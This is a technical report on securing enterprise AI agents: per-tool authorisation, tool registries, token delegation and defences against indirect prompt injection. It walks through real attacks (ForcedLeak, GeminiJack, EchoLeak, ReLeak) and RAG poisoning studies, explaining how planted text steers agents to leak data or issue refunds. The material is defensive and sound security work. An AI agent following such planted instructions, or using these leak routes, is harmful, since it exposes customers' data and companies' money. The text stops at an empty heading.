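# Per-tool authorisation and tool-registry hardening for enterprise AI agents on cloud platforms

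## How an enterprise agent reaches tools and company data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many companies build agents for their own staff or customers on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft cloud platforms, and connect them to internal documents and business systems. These are called first-party agents. Their tools are the operations they can request, such as searching documents or issuing a refund. Per-tool authorisation means deciding, outside the model, whether a particular user, agent or service may use a particular tool with particular arguments. Tool-registry hardening means protecting the catalogue from which agents load their tools, so that nobody can add a harmful tool or secretly change a safe one.

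Companies need both per-tool authorisation and tool-registry hardening because the text a model reads can change what it does, and outsiders write much of that text. Following a single request through an agent from start to finish shows where these controls fit.

The agent here belongs to an imaginary online retailer, much like the one in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The agent has four tools. `search_documents` searches the retailer's policies, product manuals and old support cases. `get_order` fetches the record of an order. `process_refund` returns money to a customer's card, and `send_email` sends a message from the retailer's support address. A customer who has logged in to the retailer's website writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

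### What the model receives

The model receives text from the software around it, which AWS calls the orchestrator, and cannot read the retailer's systems directly. In the first round, the orchestrator assembles this text from the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and four tool definitions.

A tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool expects. For `process_refund`, the schema might require an order number, an amount and a reason. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model receives a tool's schema and the results of its calls, but never the code behind it.

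The retailer's developers could write these definitions into the agent by hand, or have the agent fetch them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. MCP is already common. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent application the "host". The host creates one client for each server, and the client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns the definitions, and the host places them in the model's input.

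Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) permits a server to change its list of tools over time and to return different lists depending on the caller's authorisation. So whoever runs the server writes text that appears beside the retailer's own instructions, and can rewrite it later. A company can control which tools and tool servers its agents load through the tool registry, a catalogue of both.

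### From the model's output to the order database

To deal with the complaint, the model needs the order details. It emits a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Here the call contains the tool name `get_order` and the order number from the customer's message. The call is only text in a fixed format. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own," so nothing has happened in the retailer's systems yet.

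The software that runs a tool call depends on the set-up. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, the company's own application code usually runs the call. The company can also register a function or a gateway and have Bedrock invoke the tool, according to AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*.

The retailer's orchestrator sends the call to a gateway, a service between agents and tools that checks each call before passing it on. A gateway also saves the agent from dealing with every tool server separately. AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes one that acts as a single MCP server in front of many others. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, calls over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route or refuse a call without opening the body of the message. The name is enough to distinguish a refund from a search,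 but the gateway needs the call's arguments to distinguish a £30 refund from a £3,000 one.

A connector is software behind the gateway that links an agent, or the search index it uses, to a business system. It turns the call into a query that the order database can run. Companies don't have to write all their connectors themselves, because AWS supplies ready-made integrations with Salesforce, Slack, Jira, Asana and Zendesk, among others.

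### Whose credential opens the database

The database requires a credential, but the surrounding software attaches it, so the model doesn't need to hold one. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access for agents on its Foundry platform. In attended access, the agent works on behalf of a signed-in person and can reach only what that person may reach and has consented to. In unattended access, the agent uses its own identity and is limited to the permissions administrators have given that identity. A gateway may also have an identity. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* includes an option for the gateway to present its own service role, an AWS identity with its own permissions, to the system behind the tool.

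The retailer's customers have accounts on its website but not in its order database, so the simplest arrangement is for the support agent to query the database under its own identity, with permission to read every order. The database then receives a valid request from the agent but cannot check whether the order belongs to the customer in the chat.

Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorisation settles what they may do. The customer's login and the agent's credential both establish identity, but neither settles whether this customer, through this agent, may see this order. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. They use "principal" for any party whose authority bears on a call, which here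 includes the customer, the retailer and the agent. They also insist that the model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which some other part of the system has to authorise or refuse.

### How the result returns

The order record returns through the connector and the gateway to the orchestrator, which adds it to the conversation. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the software then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's tool call and the result. The model either makes another call or gives a final answer, and the loop ends when the model makes no more calls.

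In the second round, the model emits a call to `search_documents` with a query about damaged goods. This step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection, the RAG corpus, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The retailer's search returns a paragraph of the refund policy and perhaps a note from an old case about the same kettle. The model then emits a call to `process_refund` for £34.99, followed by a call to `send_email` with a confirmation, and finally replies to the customer.

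The model wrote the order number, the amount and the recipient's address in those calls. The customer's identity, however, comes from her login, and if the software sends it to the gateway in a signed token, nothing in the model's output can alter it. AWS makes the same distinction in its retail example, where a customer's tier comes from a token while the size of an order comes from the model.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. That works well enough when the user is an employee and the agent is about to send something in her name. It doesn't work for refunds at the retailer, because the customer in the chat wants the money. The retailer would need either a member of staff to approve refunds or a rule that software can apply on its own.

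By the end of the request, the model's input contains text from four or five places. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps servers apart by leaving the full conversation with the host and limiting each server to the information it needs, so the order server never receives the policy documents. The model, however, receives the results from all the servers together.

### The same parts on three platforms

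The three large platforms supply most of these parts under their own names. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Runtime hosts the agent, Gateway connects it to tools, and Policy checks each call through the gateway against rules that administrators write. AgentCore also has a catalogue of agents and tools called AWS Agent Registry (AiSeek, *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West*, 2026). In December 2026 AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity (ITPro, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). It also previewed Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model (ETV Bharat, *AWS re:Invent 20926*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a similar division of labour in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Agent Runtime hosts the agent, Agent Identity gives it a unique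 ID, Agent Registry lists approved tools and servers, and Agent Gateway enforces access policies on the traffic. Model Armor, a filter, scans prompts and tool responses for injection attacks and sensitive data. In Microsoft Foundry, Agent Service obtains the credential for a tool call from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity directory, and a "toolbox" puts many tools behind one MCP endpoint.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

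Suppose one of the passages from `search_documents` in the kettle example had contained a sentence written for the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. He doesn't need access to the software, because it will read his CV anyway.

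The title refers to an older attack, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can stop this with a properly built query, which makes the database treat what the user typed as data. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way. It predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, including both the retailer's instructions and a stranger's paragraph. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks these measures make injection harder, but that there is a good chance nobody will ever stop it in the way that developers can stop the database attack.

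At the retailer, text from outsiders can reach the agent in several ways. A supplier writes the product manuals, customers write the emails that end up in old support cases, and anyone who places an order can fill in the delivery instructions, which `get_order` returns with the rest of the order. Surapani and colleagues note that a tool is therefore both a system that needs protecting from the agent's calls and a source of text that may corrupt the next call.

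In the supplier example, text in a manual enters the model's input through a search. The model then emits calls that read other customers' orders under the agent's authority, and the data leaves by email. The agent has the right to see those orders, but the supplier does not. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program with authority is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. Every authentication check succeeds because the request does come from the retailer's agent with a valid credential.

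Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The retailer can't apply this rule strictly, because customers aren't allowed to issue refunds to themselves, and an agent with only a customer's privileges couldn't issue them either. The agent is meant to use authority that customers lack, on their behalf, when the retailer would agree, so the retailer has to decide on each call whether to allow it.

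### What an attacker could do with the four tools

The blast radius of an agent is everything that an attacker could read, change or send by controlling the model's output. David C recommends designing for total control, where the worst case is the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. This assumption is pessimistic, since many injections fail or only partly succeed. If the retailer's systems check only that the agent's credential is valid, the attacker gains four powers.

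- With `search_documents`, reading any passage that the search index can return, including internal notes that the retailer never meant customers to see.
- With `get_order`, reading any customer's order, with the name and address on it.
- With `process_refund`, paying out money on any order, up to whatever limit the payment system itself imposes.
- With `send_email`, sending any text to any address in the retailer's name.

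The powers are more dangerous in combination. A supplier who can only make the agent read orders gains nothing, because the records stay in the model's input and he never sees them. If he can also make it call `send_email`, he can have the records emailed out. Surapani and colleagues list this pairing, a permitted read followed by a tool that transmits, as a threat in its own right. An attacker who is himself the customer in the chat doesn't need the email tool, because the agent's reply goes to him.

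Some of the same harm can occur without an attacker, because a model can make a harmful tool call by mistake. AWS warns that a customer-service agent without proper controls could issue refunds above the authorised limit or look up one customer's data during another's session.

The blast radius depends on the tools and the credentials behind them. The model's susceptibility to injection affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but not the most damage a successful one could do. The retailer can therefore reduce the blast radius without changing the model. If the gateway checks each `get_order` call against the customer's login and refuses any order that isn't hers, the tool can return only her own orders, whatever the model outputs.

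## Why connector content and internal documents are trusted by default

A gateway check on `get_order` keeps other customers' records away from the attacker, but it leaves his sentence in the product manual, and the model will read it again the next time somebody asks about a kettle. Few companies would pay out money on a stranger's emailed instruction, but many would let an agent read the same words in an old case file because the file is in a company system behind a login.

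That trust comes from several older habits, most of which were sensible when people did the reading.

### What a login and a permission check establish

When the retailer connects its agent to its help desk, the connector presents a credential and the help desk accepts it. The retailer then knows that the content came from its own help desk, but not who wrote it. A single ticket may contain a customer's complaint, a supplier's reply and a staff member's summary, and the connector fetches all of it with the same credential. The help desk probably stores an author with each message, but the text can reach the search index without that field. The supplier's paragraph then looks just like the employee's in the model's input.

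Permission checks leave a different gap. An access control list (ACL) controls only which users and groups may open a document. Even if the retailer's search index applies every ACL correctly, which is hard, the agent can still retrieve a complaint that contains malicious instructions when a manager is allowed to read it. Her right to read the complaint doesn't give the complainant a right to direct her work. People make this distinction without thinking, but a model doesn't make it reliably, so the complaint can steer an agent that holds the manager's permissions.

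Surapani and colleagues describe this gap with two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. In an indirect prompt injection, content from a tool causes the agent to act with the user's authority, but the delegation graph shows nothing wrong. They argue that systems should use both graphs to decide whether to allow a tool call, and so also check whether the content behind the call was entitled to prompt it, which an ACL does not record.

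### What search adds

The search step in RAG removes most of the context that would make a human reader cautious. An employee who opens a suspicious email sees the unfamiliar address and clumsy subject line. The model may receive only a paragraph from the middle of that email, next to a paragraph of official policy, because search selects text by its similarity to the question and doesn't check whether the writer was honest or authorised to give instructions.

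An outsider can exploit this by writing text that an agent will retrieve when someone asks a likely question. Zenity Labs, a security research group, calls the technique "retrieval content crafting". Its example is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which researchers wrote an email that Copilot retrieved when somebody asked about the latest earnings reports. The researchers only had to guess a subject that an employee would ask about, and could do this without breaking into any system.

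### The inside of the network and the user's prompt

For decades, companies put a firewall around their network and treated traffic inside it as safer than traffic outside. Many have since moved towards "zero trust" designs, which check the user and device on every request, wherever it comes from. These checks help against a stolen laptop but do little against text an attacker has planted in a genuine record, because an approved connector retrieves that record in response to a real employee's request.

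Filters have a similar history. Developers of early chatbots worried about users talking the model into breaking its rules, so they screened what users typed. In a chatbot without tools, the user was the only outsider. Once an agent reads mail and documents, the user may be the most trustworthy of the people whose text reaches the model. Cato Networks (2025) pointed out in its account of EchoLeak that only employees could use Copilot's interface. However, anyone who could email an employee could reach the model behind it. A filter on the employee's prompt would have checked an ordinary question about earnings, not the attacker's email.

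Some products, such as Google's Model Armor, screen tool results, and Microsoft's Copilot already had a classifier for injected content before EchoLeak. A company that builds its own agent still has to check which text its filter covers, because a setting called "prompt protection" may cover only the first message.

### How outsiders write into internal stores

Business systems exist partly to collect text from outsiders. A contact form on the retailer's website creates a record in its customer database. An email to the support address becomes a ticket and later part of the case history. A supplier can send an invitation whose description appears in an employee's calendar before she accepts it, or share a file that appears in her search results.

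None of these people needs a password to the system that stores their text. A planted email can sit unread for months until someone asks a question that retrieves it, and by then nobody remembers where the record came from. Employees make the source harder to trace when they copy text between records. If an employee pastes a customer's message into a case note, the system will correctly record the employee as the note's author.

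Insiders have a different advantage, because they can already edit documents that other people's agents retrieve. For example, a warehouse clerk might be able to edit the retailer's internal page on delivery times. She can't see salaries or issue refunds, but almost everyone's questions about deliveries lead to her page. If the finance director's agent retrieves it, the clerk's text enters the input of an agent that may have the finance director's access. The clerk's own permissions haven't changed in any system that an auditor would check. An intruder who steals her password could edit the page to the same effect.

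Text that an agent writes for itself can serve the same purpose. A Noma Security white paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, describes an insider who alters an agent's long-term memory so that it schedules small recurring transfers that would look like routine activity. The company could identify the insider from the edit log, which is usually not possible with someone who submits text through a web form.

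### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Researchers have shown several of these routes working in commercial products. The three products below come from large vendors and read company data much as the retailer's agent does, though only Salesforce's Agentforce is mainly a platform on which companies build their own agents.

In ForcedLeak, the planted text came in through Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which turns submissions to a form on a company's public website into sales records. Noma Security found that an outsider could place instructions in the form's description field, which accepts tens of thousands of characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent followed those instructions and queried sensitive records with the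 access it already had.

The agent's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen records, so loading the image sent them to whoever ran the server at that address. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and an attacker could have bought it. The list was another case of default trust, because Salesforce had approved the domain under its previous owner.

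Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had secured the expired domain again and begun to enforce a list of "Trusted URLs" for Agentforce's output. Noma published its findings on 25 September, describing what an attacker could have done but naming no victims. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, writes only of organisations that "might have been affected". The fix blocked the route for sending data out but didn't remove anything that outsiders had already planted, and the published advice included searching existing leads for unusual submissions.

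### GeminiJack in Google Gemini Enterprise

GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data, and Vertex AI Search, its service for building search tools. Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An outsider could send instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. An employee's routine search then triggered the attack, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the message or follow a link. The data again left through the address of an image in the answer.

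SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma calling the flaw "an architectural weakness" in how such systems work. By Noma's account, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their search indexes and separated the two products, a broader fix than lengthening a list of approved addresses. Noma published the attack in December 2025, about six months after finding it, and reported no thefts from real customers.

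### ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The most recent case, EchoLeak from June 2025, is the most informative because Microsoft had already repaired a flaw of the same kind. The attack needed a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how it evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected content, got around Copilot's removal of links, and then sent data out through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft patched the flaw and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

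On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three new attacks under the name ReLeak. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), the fullest press account, describes how they work. An outsider sends an email, which can stay unread. When an employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email while answering, then collects confidential information that the employee is allowed to see. All three attacks start this way but differ in how they send the data out.

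- In one, the browser loads an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's own Bing servers pass the data on to an outside address.
- Another uses Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot creates. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background, and in the tests they sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.
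- The last breaks the network isolation of Copilot's code interpreter, a sealed environment in which the assistant runs small programs. Microsoft's documentation had guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave it.

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis used a route through Bing similar to the first of these in an attack called SearchLeak, but the victim had to click a link, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. By late August, Cato had found a version that needed no click. Copilot's newer abilities, such as creating files and running code, had also created more ways to extract the data.

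Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so at least one flaw stayed open for nearly three months after the last report. Agents that companies build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

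Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published ReLeak. Microsoft said the same about EchoLeak, and Varonis presented SearchLeak as a demonstration. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that security companies with products to sell have found a problem that criminals don't exploit.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers were looking for flaws, and a company would have trouble noticing the theft on its own. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article for forensic investigators, lists three things they would need to match across separate logs: the incoming email, the employee's legitimate question and the outgoing request. Each looks harmless alone. In the attack through background file processing, Microsoft's servers send the request, so the customer may have no log of it to inspect.

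The attacks may also be getting easier to find. Cato used AI agents, under its researchers' direction, to write test scenarios, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Criminals can build a similar system, although they would need a target whose secrets are valuable enough to justify the effort.

### Experiments on poisoned document collections

The three cases show that planted text can work, and experiments on RAG corpora give some idea of how often. In the best-known, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added false texts to public collections used for testing question-answering systems. One collection held 2,681,468 passages. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer and planted five texts that supported it. The model gave that answer to 97% of the questions.

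Five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million can still influence the model's answer, because the model never receives most of the collection. In the main experiments, search passed it only the five passages that best matched the question, so the planted texts had to outrank only the genuine passages that also matched it closely. The size of a large company's archive therefore provides little protection, though having many good documents that answer the same question provides more.

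In 2025, Baolei Zhang and colleagues showed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a single planted text per question could be enough for an attack to succeed. Zhang and another group of colleagues compared 13 attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also from 2025. The attacks worked well on the standard collections but much less well on expanded versions of them. None of the defences protected the systems robustly, and agents that used RAG were also vulnerable.

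These rates don't transfer directly to the retailer, because the attackers knew the exact questions in advance and needed only a wrong answer, which is easier to get than a series of harmful tool calls. A supplier can still guess that somebody will ask how to handle a cracked kettle, though.

The experiments also show a kind of poisoning that needs no instructions. For example, a planted passage might falsely state that the retailer refunds damaged kettles at three times their price. A filter that looks for commands will miss the passage because it contains none, and a model trained to ignore commands in documents will still treat the claim as true. A gateway rule that limits a refund to the price on the order would stop the payment.

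### The case for trusting internal text

Companies have good reasons to trust their own documents. The retailer connected its agent to the refund policy so that the agent would follow it, for example by refunding a cracked lid without a return if the policy allows that. Employees also ask agents to follow the steps in an onboarding guide or handle a customer's emailed request. An agent that ignored all instructions in documents would be safe from planted ones, but it could do almost none of this work.

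Internal writers are also easier to hold to account than strangers, because they have contracts and most systems log their edits. Nearly everything they write is honest, so even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the retailer's agent reads 20,000 passages a day, and two contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 99% of planted passages and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones would raise about 100 false alarms a day, along with the two real ones. Staff would soon stop checking the alerts, and if the filter blocked passages automatically, about 100 customers or colleagues a day could get worse answers.

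Support messages are particularly likely to set off false alarms. Customers write things like "please ignore my last email" and "send it to my new address instead", which resemble what an attacker might write.

These arguments justify trusting the refund policy, but not trusting another text just because it came through the same connector. Many of the drawbacks of suspicion shrink if a company can tell the two apart.

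### Closing the exits

Salesforce's main repair stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses but did not address the planted text. Willison, a developer whose exchange with Baibhav Bista is cited by David C, prefers this kind of repair. An agent has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, and he thinks the ability to send is generally the easiest to remove.

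Blocking the routes by which data can leave is good advice for an agent that only answers questions. ReLeak shows how hard this is in a large product, where data leaked through new routes in servers and file processors that Microsoft itself ran. The retailer's problem is simpler because it gave its agent `send_email` on purpose. It can restrict the recipient to the logged-in customer's address, but it can't remove the tool without losing the confirmation messages. Blocking these routes also doesn't prevent a false refund, which harms the retailer without any data leaving.

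### Screening tool results and training models

A filter on tool results is worth having because it stops careless attacks and gives the company a record of attempts. But attackers can keep trying, since emails cost almost nothing to send. Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each version of a planted email has a 1% chance of passing the filter, and the versions succeed or fail independently, an attacker who sends 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

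Training has a similar weakness. Developers can reward a model for ignoring instructions in retrieved text, and this has helped a good deal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its tests of agents that use a web browser, and said this still left a meaningful risk. Anthropic measured that rate using its own attacker, and browsing differs from searching company files.

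*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) independently tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including filters and specially trained models. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They had more time and skill than a typical criminal, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Still, a company that relies on a filter to protect refunds should plan for an attacker who has studied it.

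### Labelling where text came from

Provenance labels record who wrote a passage and how it arrived. The simplest labels are added to the model's input. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of marking outside text so that the model could distinguish it from the developer's instructions, a technique they called spotlighting. The marks cut the success rate of their test attacks from above 50% to below 2%. Nasr and colleagues later broke spotlighting and other defences. The model can disregard a label in its input because the label is only more text.

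A label that software keeps outside the model is more reliable. For example, if the retailer's orchestrator records that the current conversation has included a supplier's manual, a gateway could refuse any email to an outside address for the rest of that conversation, whatever the model outputs. This is a crude form of information-flow control, and it implements the provenance half of the decision that Surapani and colleagues describe.

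Such labels depend on accurate authorship records. A connector has to copy the author from the source system, and many business records have several authors. The case note with a pasted customer message would get an employee's label. A cautious company could label a whole ticket as external if any outsider contributed to it, but then almost every ticket would be external and the refund agent would be restricted most of the time. The insider with an editable page would still be labelled internal. A more useful label in her case would show whether somebody responsible for the page had approved the latest version.

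### Keeping external records apart

The retailer could also keep externally written text out of the searches that guide decisions. It might hold its approved policies in one index, which only a few named people can change, and put manuals, emails and old cases in another. An agent deciding on a refund would take its rules only from the approved index, so the supplier's manual could not displace the refund policy from the model's input. The approved index would also need little screening, which would reduce false alarms.

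For a white paper, Noma examined hundreds of popular tool servers and add-ons and found that half of the tool servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and reached sensitive data in the same set of tools. Noma sells security for agents and has an interest in such findings, but the combination is easy to create by accident because each tool looks reasonable by itself.

Separation can't be complete, because a support agent has to read complaints. One answer is to have a model with no tools read the customer's message and return only an order number and a refund reason from a fixed list. Software checks that these values have the right form and passes them to a second agent, which can call `process_refund` but never sees the message. The retailer loses some detail, and customers with unusual problems will need help from a person. A planted sentence could still make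 the first model choose the wrong reason, which might get a customer a £34.99 refund that the policy would have denied.

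## Whose authority a tool call carries

If a planted sentence gets past these measures and the model follows it, the damage depends on the credential that software attaches to the next tool call. For `get_order`, the retailer has three broad choices. It can let the agent share an account that other programs already use, give the agent its own identity, or pass on the authority of the customer in the chat.

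### A shared service account

A service account is a login for software rather than a person. The retailer probably already has one that its website, warehouse software and nightly sales report all use to query the order database. Connecting the agent with the same account takes minutes, because somebody only has to copy a password into the connector's settings.

The database then receives the same account name whichever program sends the query. An injected instruction can make `get_order` fetch any customer's order, because the account can read them all. If a developer later gives the agent a tool that runs free-form queries, the attacker can also use the permissions the account was given for other programs, such as the warehouse software's permission to change a delivery address.

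The audit log shows only that some program with the password read a particular order at 14:02. An investigator has to match the time against the orchestrator's logs to learn whether that program was the agent, and in which conversation, and on a busy afternoon several conversations may fit. If the retailer suspects a leak, changing the password also interrupts the website and the warehouse.

### An identity for the agent

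When the support agent has its own identity, the database receives a name that only that agent uses. Administrators can allow the agent to read only orders, and can disable it without affecting the warehouse. They can also distinguish its queries from everyone else's in the log.

This is the arrangement from the kettle example, so an injected instruction can still fetch any customer's order unless the gateway blocks the call. The log can't show which customer the agent was serving when it read a record. This hardly matters for an agent that looks for late deliveries overnight, since no user is present.

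### Delegated access

Under delegated access, the order system receives both the customer's name and the agent's. The retailer's database has no accounts for customers, so the retailer would have to put an order service in front of it. That service would accept tokens from the website's login and return only the orders of the customer named in the token. A planted sentence in the kettle conversation could then make `get_order` fetch the kettle customer's own orders, but nobody else's.

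Delegation protects much less when the user has wide access. In the ReLeak attacks, Copilot collected only information that the employee could already open, and the theft was still worthwhile. A finance director's delegated agent may well reach more than an agent with a narrow identity of its own.

The log of a delegated call is the most informative of the three, but it doesn't prove the customer wanted the call. If a supplier's text causes the model to look up her old orders, the log will record a valid request on her behalf. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. To let the customer contest a call, the retailer would also have to keep the conversation and the passages the model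 read.

### Exchanging the customer's token

A token is a piece of data that a login service issues and other software accepts as evidence of identity or permission. Most such tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without learning their password. In OAuth, the service that issues tokens is called an authorisation server.

The agent should exchange the customer's website token for a narrower one before calling the order service. The website token may also let its holder change her address or close her account, so the agent shouldn't forward it. The exchange works as follows, leaving out the gateway for now.

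1. The customer logs in, and the authorisation server issues a user token with her customer number.
2. The website passes this token to the orchestrator along with her message. The model never receives it.
3. When the model emits a `get_order` call, the orchestrator sends the authorisation server the user token and the agent's own credential, and asks for a token for the order service.
4. The authorisation server verifies both, checks that this agent may act for customers, and issues the exchanged token.
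5. The orchestrator attaches the new token to the call. The order service verifies it and returns the order if it belongs to the customer.

With made-up values, the three credentials might contain the following.

| | User token | Agent credential | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies | Customer 4417 | The support agent | Customer 4417, with the support agent acting for her |
| Audience (who should accept it) | The website | The authorisation server | The order service |
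| Scope (what it permits) | Her whole account | Requesting tokens for customers | Reading orders |
| Expiry | One hour | Renewed by the platform | Five minutes |

The scope permits reading orders in general, and the customer number limits that to her orders. The short expiry helps if somebody steals the token from a log, but it does little against prompt injection, because the attack happens while the token is valid and the orchestrator will fetch another when it expires.

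On Foundry, Microsoft's Agent Service handles the token exchange for the developer. The application passes the user's token to Agent Service, which exchanges it for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. When no user is present, Agent Service obtains a token for the agent itself and exchanges it for one whose audience is the downstream service.

### Why another server must refuse the token

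The agent may also use a delivery company's parcel-tracking server. The agent sends that server a token with each call, so the delivery company, or anyone who breaks into its server, could copy the token and present it to the retailer's order service. The token would have a genuine signature, identify a real customer and still be unexpired, but its audience field would list the parcel-tracking server instead of the order service. If the order service ignores that field, any server the agent calls can impersonate the agent to the order service.

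Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the target server whenever it requests a token. That server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Clients must name the target server even if the authorisation server doesn't support this, in which case it has no effect.

The same rule applies to the retailer's gateway, which needs one token from the agent and a different one for the order service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the client's token to the system behind it. If the gateway passed on the agent's token, the order service would have to accept tokens meant for the gateway, which would defeat the purpose of the audience check.

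Microsoft's instructions for Foundry are hard to reconcile with this. Microsoft tells developers to set the audience to the downstream service, such as Azure Storage, rather than the MCP server's address, yet Agent Service passes the resulting token to the MCP server. If the MCP server and the downstream service are separate systems, the MCP server receives a token that the downstream service will accept. A company that connects a third party's MCP server this way should check which token the server receives.

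### Requiring both permissions

A delegated call should succeed only if the user and the agent both have permission to make it. If U is the set of calls that the user may make, A the set that the agent may make, and S the set that the token's scope covers, the permitted calls are

U ∩ A ∩ S

where ∩ means "in both sets". Say the kettle customer can view her three orders and change their delivery addresses. The agent can view all 400,000 orders but can't change an address, and the token's scope is reading orders. The intersection contains three calls, one to view each of her orders.

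A token that carries both names doesn't enforce this rule by itself. If the order service checks only the customer's permissions, an agent with a broad enough scope may be able to change her address. If it checks only the agent's permissions, the agent can again access all 400,000 orders.

The intersection is empty for refunds because customers can't issue them. The retailer could solve this by giving customers a new permission to receive refunds on their own orders through the support agent. Customers still couldn't issue their own refunds directly, and the agent could refund only orders belonging to the customer in the conversation. Limiting the refund amount requires a separate rule about the call's arguments, because neither the customer's identity nor the agent's sets a limit.

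### When one agent calls another

Some companies split work between agents. The retailer's support agent might have no refund tool and instead ask a finance agent, whose own identity lets it refund any order up to £500. If the finance agent receives only an order number and an amount, it can check that the request came from the support agent, but it then issues the refund under its own authority. The customer had a claim on only three orders, but a request from her conversation could trigger a refund on any order up to £500.

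The request's origin can be lost when one agent calls another. The payment system's log records the finance agent as the caller, the finance agent's log records the support agent, and only the support agent's log identifies the customer. If any of the three logs is missing or its timestamps don't match the others, nobody can trace the payment to a person.

Surapani and colleagues order the parties in layers, from the human user through the company, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. They hold that authority should only shrink as it passes down, and warn that sub-agents can bring their own credentials and memories, which let authority drift. Repeating the token exchange at each step would help, because the finance agent would receive a token that still names the customer and has a scope no wider than the previous token's.

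This works for a simple chain, but delegation can also branch and merge. A finance agent that pays the day's refunds in one batch acts for hundreds of customers in a single call, and one customer's token can't authorise the whole batch. The retailer would have to pay each refund separately or check each line of the batch against the request that produced it.

### Agent identities on the three platforms

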